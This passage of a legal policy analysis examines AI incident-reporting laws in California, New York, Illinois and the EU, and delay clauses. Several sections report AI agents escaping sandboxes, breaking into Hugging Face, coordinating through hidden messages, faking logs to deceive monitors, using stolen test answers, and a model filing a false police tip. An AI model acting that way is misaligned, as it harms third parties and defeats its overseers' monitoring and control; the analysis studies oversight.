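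A judge would also ask whether a measure that restricts less speech would work. For example, the developer could announce the danger but leave out the technique, or the government could restrict access to the model, as it did in June. But the developer might refuse to leave anything out, and restricting one company's model would be useless if other capable models were already public.

The government would then need legal authority, and there is no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for hacking. The lack of such a law is perhaps the most serious objection today, though Congress could pass one. The *Bernstein* panel's complaints suggest that it would need clear criteria, a short fixed period and a quick hearing at which the government has to prove its case to a judge.

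Finally, the argument assumes that officials would use the power honestly, and Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon gives reason to doubt that. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the judge called the evidence for designating the company a supply chain risk "slim". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the judge found unlawful retaliation. A divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, so judges disagree about how far to trust the government's account. A judge could examine secret evidence in private, as Warren did, but would still depend on government experts to explain much of it.

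A 60-day order covering only the technique might be constitutional if Congress had authorised it and the evidence was very strong. An order that also barred the developer from saying that power grids were in danger would be much harder to defend, because hospitals could use that warning to check their generators and attackers would gain little from it.

### China's draft export controls

China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but leaves out foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick's order, by contrast, cut off this kind of use. Under China's draft, a developer could keep its foreign customers as long as it did not install a restricted model abroad.

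Much like the American rules, the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. It also offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the government adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

As reported, the draft regulates technology transfers, so a Chinese developer could still announce what its model can do. China's rules on software flaws restrict speech more directly by forbidding people who find a flaw from publishing it too early. A Chinese developer also has less protection if officials extend the draft's controls to announcements, because Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating freedom of speech.

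## What incident reporting laws require

Some laws, by contrast, push developers to disclose sooner. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require developers to report certain incidents, mostly within days. The reports go to officials rather than the public. These duties usually apply after something has gone wrong, so a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a test normally does not have to report it.

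### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models, and the California Legislature defined four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
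- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The catastrophic harm category requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, which does not include a fall in a company's share price. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

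CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold that would cover more of the recent hacking incidents. The law's findings describe incident reports as a way to help the state respond when threatening capabilities emerge, but the law does not include the emergence of a capability in its list of things to report.

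The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Suppose engineers discover that an escaped model is about to interfere with a hospital's ventilators but hasn't yet hurt anyone. Most engineers would presumably call the authorities, but the law would require a call within 24 hours only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the definition describes.

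The report can be very short. It gives the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. Developers and members of the public file through the same confidential online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports, but can choose whether to review those from the public.

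The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't get one by asking the state. The Legislature exempted them out of concern that the details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption doesn't stop the developer from publishing its own report. Officials may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, security or public safety.

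From 1 January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. An incident that a developer reports in February 2027 might therefore not appear in a summary until 2028. Because few companies train frontier models, readers may be able to guess which one an entry is about, which gives the office a reason to keep the summaries vague.

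Large developers must send the office summaries of internal risk every three months, unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries. California is most likely to learn about a dangerous model before its release through these summaries, but they cover only risks from the developer's own use of the model. A developer could assess that risk as low because it keeps the model on a secure network, even if criminals could do serious harm with the model.

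A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. A developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

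### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought an earlier version imposed broad duties without enough detail, and she signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

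The main difference for incidents is the deadline, which is 72 hours instead of 15 days, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, so the department may be able to clarify the duties without new legislation. When Hochul signed the first version, her office said the penalties were up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

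Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also has a 72-hour deadline. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Suppose engineers find suspicious logs on a Monday and confirm on Friday that a model caused an injury. If Monday's logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the report to Illinois is due on Thursday, a day before the confirmation. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on Friday and had 15 days from then to report it.

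According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, many of the substantive obligations start in 2028, but Wilson Sonsini explains that most provisions start on 1 January 2027, and that the requirements for published safety frameworks and independent audits start later. Incident reporting in Illinois therefore appears to start in January 2027, at the same time as in New York.

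The audits are the other important difference. A large developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These could reveal some weaknesses, but the auditors check whether the developer is complying with the law and don't have to publish a list of what its unreleased models can do.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers a wider group of developers than the American state laws. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. Article 55 requires providers of these models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

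A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to one or more deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines for an initial report:

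| What happened | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Developers must report a power cut sooner than a death. One plausible reason is that authorities can still limit the damage from a power cut, whereas it can take time to work out whether a model contributed to a death. The deadlines for infrastructure failures and security breaches start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

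European reports are also much more detailed than American ones. The developer must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model involved, its own response and, once known, the root cause. It must also include relevant patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses connected to the incident. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

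Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still obey Article 55 and show in some other way that it reports quickly enough.

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they receive, including trade secrets, source code and information that affects public or national security. They may request only data that is strictly necessary. They can still exchange information with each other and issue warnings, which gives them some room to alert the public. Like California's exemption, the article restricts the officials who receive a report and leaves the developer free to publish.

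The reporting duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, several hundred times California's penalty for a single violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

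### The four laws compared

| Law | Enforceable | Ordinary deadline | Who gets the report | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The same four items |
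| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after reasonable belief | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | The same four items |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Chain of events, harm, response, root cause and related near misses |

IRMI, an insurance education company, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* list what incident reports to New York and Illinois must include. Because the three states require the same basic facts, a developer could send one report to all of them within 72 hours. California's longer deadline would then matter less, at least for companies that the other two laws also cover.

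### Why a dangerous capability is rarely an incident

Most of these laws deal with what a model has done rather than what it is capable of doing. The next table applies the Californian and European definitions to five invented cases. In all but the first, the model is on the European market.

| Event | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks | No | No |
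| During ordinary work, a model deceives its developer's monitors and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe | Yes, within 15 days | Only if it leads to serious harm or a serious security breach |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
| Criminals direct a model to attack a hospital, and two patients die | Probably not | Yes, within 10 days |
| A model escapes its developer's control and seriously injures one person | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 15 days |

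California's law would probably not require the developer to report the two deaths. The criminals directed the model, so the developer did not lose control of it, and the case falls well short of a catastrophe. The European definition is wider here because it includes harm the model contributed to only indirectly. California's is wider in the deception case, where a developer has to report a warning sign even if no harm has resulted.

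Neither law covers the hospital capability, although officials might learn more about future danger from it than from any of the other cases. The developer could know about it for a year without having to report it under either law. If the model used the capability on a real hospital, the developer might have to report the incident within days, depending on the damage and the law.

The deception category has a similar limit. SB 53 excludes deception in tests designed to catch models evading their monitors. This makes some sense, because a developer that tested its models thoroughly would otherwise have to file many reports about behaviour it had provoked. But such tests may provide the clearest evidence that a model could evade its monitors in real use, and the state won't necessarily see that evidence.

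The wording also gives developers some reason not to investigate thoroughly, because a deadline that starts on discovery never starts if they don't find the incident. The Illinois standard of reasonable belief helps a little, because a developer can't wait until it is certain to report, but the deadline still doesn't start until the developer learns the facts that support that belief.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. Singer and colleagues think California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A list of reportable incidents limited mostly to deaths, injuries and catastrophes is a poor source of such evidence, since the state would ideally learn from near misses before anyone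 dies.

### What developers have to publish

Other duties make capabilities public, mainly when a developer releases a model. SB 53 requires a transparency report at deployment, but for smaller frontier developers this can be little more than a product description that lists the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them.

A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can include these in a model card it already plans to publish. The law requires only summaries, so a company could report that a model crossed a hacking threshold without publishing the test scores behind that conclusion.

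The transparency report is due when the developer makes the model available to a third party for use, even if the public can't use it yet. Suppose a developer gives a model to the US government on day 0, to trusted partners on day 30 and to everyone on day 90. The government's access probably doesn't count as deployment if its main purpose is evaluation. But the developer has probably deployed the model once the partners start using it to repair their own software, so the report would be due by day 30.

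The line between evaluation and deployment is not always clear. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the company published its model card in April 2026. Those weeks could count as deployment if the partners were mainly fixing their own systems, but not if they were mainly helping Anthropic evaluate the model.

Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader should therefore at least learn, for example, that a passage about biological risks was removed to protect public safety. Developers don't need approval before redacting, but the Attorney General could later challenge a redaction, and the original text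 would still exist.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that has found the hospital capability can decline to discuss it, but risks breaking the law if it tells a reporter that none of its models could cause a catastrophe when its own tests suggest otherwise. The ban is better than letting companies mislead people, but it doesn't make them disclose the capability any sooner.

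The company must explain in its published safety framework how it deals with internal use and what thresholds it uses to decide whether a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, which gives outsiders some idea of what it is looking for. It must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It doesn't have to announce that a particular unreleased model has crossed a threshold, unless it has promised to do so in the framework. Since a large developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework, such a promise would be one of the few ways to turn voluntary disclosure of an unreleased model's abilities into a legal duty.

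In Europe, developers that have signed the Code send the AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks by the time they put it on the market. They publish a summary only if the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. European officials therefore learn far more about a new model than the law guarantees to the public.

### The gap for unreleased models

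None of these publication duties covers a model that the company doesn't release, and European officials may learn little about such a model either. The Code's report isn't due until the model is on the market, and the AI Act's recitals exclude models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that only helps its developer do research could fit that description.

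The EU does get one early signal. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, or of knowing that it will. This can happen well before release, but the threshold is based on computing power, so officials learn that a company is training a very large model and still have to find out what it can do.

SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. If a developer discovers in October that a model it released in April can do something dangerous, perhaps because someone has found better ways to prompt it, the law does not clearly require a new report. The Code does require the developer to update the report it gave the AI Office if it has good reason to think its earlier conclusion about the model's risks no longer holds. That update goes to officials first, and perhaps only to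 them.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for advice on changing California's AI laws. One request was to update the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently disclosed. The recommendations came out on 18 November.

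Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Newsom's plan would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would also have to report more kinds of incident and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) adds that the plan would extend disclosure rules to loss-of-control incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

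A 48-hour deadline would be tighter than those in New York and Illinois. Early reports would contain more mistakes, since a company often can't reconstruct within two days what a model did. That seems acceptable if the developer can correct the report later, as SB 53 already allows. The wider definition would probably matter more. An incident in which a model escaped and broke into another company without injuring anyone could become reportable. Today it counts only if it fits the deception category or does catastrophic damage.

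The hospital capability would still not be an incident. But the recommendations would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). An independent tester might then discover the capability before the model was released. How much this would help depends on whether, and how soon, the tester has to tell the state.

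The plan would also give the state power to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Officials can hardly use either power well if they learn about a model only after it has harmed someone, so these proposals strengthen the case for earlier reporting.

For now they are only recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Meanwhile, the state can use other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

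### The federal bills

The proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act would go further than any of the state laws by making dangerous capabilities themselves reportable. Developers would have seven days to report them. A developer that found the hospital capability on 3 March would have to report it by 10 March, even if it had no plans to release the model. The report would go to the government, so the public could still have to wait to learn about the capability.

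This approach could let officials start protecting hospitals before an attack, but it is hard to decide when a developer has discovered a capability. A model may succeed once in 200 attempts in March, ten times in April after engineers improve the test, and reliably in June. Reporting the first success would give officials too much weak evidence, but waiting for reliable success could leave them little time to prepare.

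Congress could tie the reporting duty to the thresholds that companies already set in their safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's "critical" rating for hacking. Developers would then know what to look for, and officials would get fewer reports about trivial results. But a company could avoid reporting by setting its threshold higher, so the government would probably need to set a minimum standard.

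Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the state laws if Congress passed it. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, so how much of the state's reporting system survived would depend on the wording Congress chose. If Congress overrode the state duties without creating an equally strong federal one, developers could have fewer deadlines than they do now.

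SB 53 also lets developers meet its incident reporting requirements by following a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. Once a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, breaking that standard violates SB 53. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could be responsible for enforcing a reporting duty without receiving the reports.

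Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse if they are still pending when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

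## When a delay meets a reporting duty

A developer facing a reporting deadline may already have promised a partner confidentiality and agreed to a waiting period with officials. The reporting duty conflicts with these commitments less often than one might expect, because most reporting laws require disclosure to officials, while most delays apply to public disclosure. When they do conflict, fairly old legal rules determine which obligation prevails, though no court appears to have applied those rules to a frontier AI law yet.

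### Which obligation comes first

A private contract can't cancel a statutory duty. Section 3513 of California's Civil Code lets people waive a law that exists solely for their own benefit, but not one that exists for a public reason. The California Legislature described timely incident reports as essential for keeping public authorities informed, so a developer could hardly argue that private parties can waive SB 53's reporting duty.

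Most confidentiality agreements make an exception for legally required reports. If an agreement required 30 days' notice to the other party before disclosure, the developer would still have to file its report within 15 days, and a claim for breach of contract would probably fail. The outcome is less clear if the developer tells the state more than the short statement SB 53 requires, because the other party could argue that any further detail broke the contract.

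A developer's contract with a federal body overrides SB 53, but only where the two "strictly" conflict. The Pentagon could therefore use a contract to prevent a report, but a bank could not. The word "strictly" suggests that the developer must be unable to obey both. A federal contract that forbids telling anyone about an incident would meet that test, but one that requires approval before publication probably would not, because a confidential report isn't a publication. The exceptions in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover only academic research and certain state-backed research bodies, so the same federal contract might not excuse the developer under that act.

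A developer can fulfil its reporting duty with a confidential report while it delays public disclosure. New York, like California, exempts incident reports from its public records law, and it extends the exemption to copies that its officials pass to other government bodies. But a state can't exempt anything from the federal Freedom of Information Act. If California sent a report to a federal agency, a journalist could request it from the agency, which would need a federal ground to refuse, such as the protection for confidential commercial information. Nobody seems to have made such a request. A developer that describes an incident on its blog still has to file a report with the state.

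A government request does not suspend a statute unless the statute allows it. California's data-breach law lets the police postpone a notice, but SB 53 has no such clause, and a court would probably infer that the Legislature left it out on purpose. A federal request doesn't change this, because it isn't law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not by itself make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules.

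Federal officials might point instead to *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). In that case the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with the president's agreements with foreign governments. The ruling might help if a report to California somehow endangered an international agreement, but it seems a poor fit for an ordinary request to hold back a model for 30 days.

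A federal secrecy order, however, can override a state reporting duty, because valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law under the Constitution and SB 53's own terms. A developer could leave a classified test result out of its report to California, but it would still have to report the rest. It could usually report that a model had injured someone on a certain date without revealing the test result.

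Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic restricted access to two models but did not restrict what the company could say, so it did not test this rule. It is unclear whether such a letter would override a state law if the letter's own legal basis was doubtful. American law does not override the EU's AI Act, so a developer could be ordered by the US government not to disclose something that the EU requires it to report, with no court able to rule on both obligations.

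### One break-in and three deadlines

Suppose that on Tuesday 1 September 2026 a Californian developer discovers that its model has broken into a company that runs software for insulin pumps. The model did this during ordinary programming work and faked its logs to deceive the developer's monitors. The developer accepts that this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the break-in is a critical safety incident under SB 53.

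An outside evaluator working at the developer found the faked logs, but has promised not to publish anything until the developer has reviewed its report. The model got in through a previously unknown flaw in a file server that thousands of companies use. The developer tells the server's maker about the flaw the same day and agrees to a 90-day embargo.

| Date | What is due | Who knows what |
|---|---|---|
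| 1 September (day 0) | Nothing | The developer and the evaluator know about the break-in; the server's maker knows about the flaw |
| 2 September (24 hours) | A warning to the police or a safety agency, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The agency knows about the danger |
| 16 September (day 15) | A report to the Office of Emergency Services | The office knows the date, why the incident qualifies, and roughly what happened |
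| 30 November (day 90) | Publication of the flaw | Everyone knows about the flaw, but perhaps not about the model |

Whether the 24-hour deadline applies depends on what the model could do to the pumps. If it could change patients' doses, the developer must warn an authority by 2 September. If it could only read old invoices, officials might not hear about the break-in until 16 September.

The pump company is missing from the table because SB 53 requires the developer to tell officials but not the company. The developer would still be reckless to stay silent, and would risk a lawsuit. Suppose the developer calls the company on 2 September and the company finds that the model copied patients' medical records. California's data-breach law would then give the company 30 days, until 2 October, to notify those patients, and the notice might not mention AI.

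The evaluator's promise doesn't change these dates, because the developer has the duty to report. The embargo doesn't change them either. The developer can write that the model used an unpatched flaw in another company's software, without naming the software. It could add the name in an amended report once a patch is out.

The embargo might end much sooner than day 90. Many finders allow only seven days once attackers are using a flaw, and a break-in by a model arguably counts as such use. If so, the details would come out on 8 September, before any report to the state was due.

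Now suppose a federal official asks the developer on 5 September to say nothing for 60 days. The developer could agree to publish nothing until 4 November, but it would still have to file its report by 16 September.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face told the public about the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion "earlier this week" by an autonomous AI agent. The company did not know which model the agent used. It had reported the incident to law enforcement and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI's technical report later dated the compromise to 11–13 July, so Hugging Face disclosed it about three days after it ended.

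OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led staff to the hacking test involved, but they decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a software service inside OpenAI. The company told the service's vendor about the flaw the next day and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

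OpenAI's routine for reporting software flaws thus worked within a day, but its routine for escalating strange behaviour did not. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The vendor could start repairing its software, but nobody warned Hugging Face, which the agents had not yet broken into.

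Another alert came on 19 July. The next day OpenAI connected the activity to the break-in and informed Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July, one day after making the connection but about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

The statement of 21 July was explicitly preliminary, and people soon asked for more details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted the company to share far more so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked for a detailed transcript. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions on 23 July because the investigation was ongoing. The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic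 congressman from Texas, called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents.

OpenAI released further details in stages. On 28 July it said that its models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident. At a security conference in early August, its staff described how the agents had cooperated. The technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement, alongside METR and Redwood's separate investigation.

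Even then the account was incomplete. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* records that researchers at Parse published their own reconstruction on 25 September. They found that the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack. OpenAI said the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

Publishing in stages allows an early warning to others, and OpenAI would have made more mistakes if it had tried to explain everything on 21 July. But every stage except Hugging Face's statement and the outside reconstructions depended on OpenAI's willingness to talk.

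### Did SB 53 require a report?

Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed the question for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, shortly after OpenAI's first statement. They ruled out three of SB 53's four categories because those require death, injury or catastrophic damage. They divided the remaining category, deception, into three elements.

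For the reporting duty to apply, the models must have used deceptive techniques against their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. They bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which could meet this requirement. But they may have just used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they did.

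The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met this element. The models were taking a test, but it measured hacking skill in a closed environment and was not meant to provoke an attack on a real company.

The hardest requirement to meet was that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The models' skill made a future catastrophe more plausible, but most improvements in AI do that too. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the law "arguably" did not require a report.

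Later evidence somewhat strengthens the case for reporting. The outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking logs looks much more like deception than taking a shortcut does. In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that models could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. A regulator could quote that statement as evidence of increased risk, but it does not show that a catastrophe on SB 53's scale had become materially more likely.

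Press accounts were more categorical. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. This omits the law's deception category. KQED also reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit the deception. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* said that none of the summer's break-ins triggered the law.

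The state took the same view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold". His office receives the reports, so its view matters, but he spoke 16 days before the technical report and the outside investigation appeared. Only a court could settle the question, but the Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

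If the incident did qualify, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. Counting from the alert of 27 June, a report on the agents' behaviour inside OpenAI would have been due on 12 July, while the attack on Hugging Face was under way. Counting from 5 July, the deadline would have been 20 July, and counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models to the break-in, it would have been 4 August. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew, so their report doesn't help much in choosing between these dates.

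An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had told law enforcement and other authorities about the incident. Some officials therefore knew about it, whether or not SB 53 required a report. The weakness is relying on the company to decide which officials to tell and what to tell them.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer must establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, although reports are supposed to help officials discover these things. They would base the duty on whether an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in hacking or biology, or exposes a security failure. Where a full report would interfere with containing the incident, they suggest a simple notice first and the details later. That would also suit incidents involving an embargoed flaw, because the notice could omit the flaw.

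### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for laws that force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and by strengthening cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which would clearly include the Hugging Face break-in.

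In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted that OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told him that the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't easily afford the extra staff and monitoring. OpenAI had made much the same argument when it opposed state rules in 2025. Kimura also thought the rules' protections might be necessary.

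The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, so lawmakers had little time to act on it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Newsom has since included the idea of reporting more loss-of-control incidents in his November recommendations.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

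In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed this publicly on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which its models had acted on real websites without permission. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". That suggests they heard about it in September or early October, before the public did.

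Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report, since the tip injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI's proposed definition would not have covered it either, because a public tip form has no security controls to get past.

Slow detection seems to have caused most of the delay in this case, as it did with the earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic found in July. A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped much in either case, because the deadline would have started only when somebody noticed the problem. Requiring developers to monitor their tests, as OpenAI proposed, might have helped more.

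### Laws that contain a power to delay

Laws on data breaches and listed companies often require a company to inform customers or investors, so legislators and regulators have had to consider when an announcement might do harm. Their answers show what a delay clause in an AI law could look like.

| Law | Who approves the delay | Grounds | Time limit | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's data-breach law | A law enforcement agency | Notice would impede a criminal investigation | None; notice must follow promptly once the agency's concern has passed | Hard to trace, as agencies need not publish their requests |
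| US health privacy rules | A law enforcement official | Notice would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security | The time stated in writing, or 30 days after an oral request | Also hard to trace |
| The SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents | The US Attorney General | Substantial risk to national security or public safety | 30 days, then 30 more, then 60 more in extraordinary national security cases | AT&T in 2024 |
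| The EU's Market Abuse Regulation | The company itself | Immediate disclosure would probably harm its legitimate interests | None, while the conditions hold | Routine, for example during merger talks |

American health rules limit how long an informal request can delay disclosure. A police officer who telephones a hospital can delay its notice to patients for up to 30 days, and any longer delay requires a written statement that specifies the period. A similar rule could have helped OpenAI in June, when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 and the two sides later disagreed about whether the company had needed permission to end the wait.

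The SEC's rule normally gives a listed company four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. To delay disclosure, the company needs the Attorney General to determine that disclosing would be too dangerous and to notify the SEC in writing. A police investigation alone is not enough. The delay can last up to 120 days, divided into three periods, and the SEC can grant more time by order.

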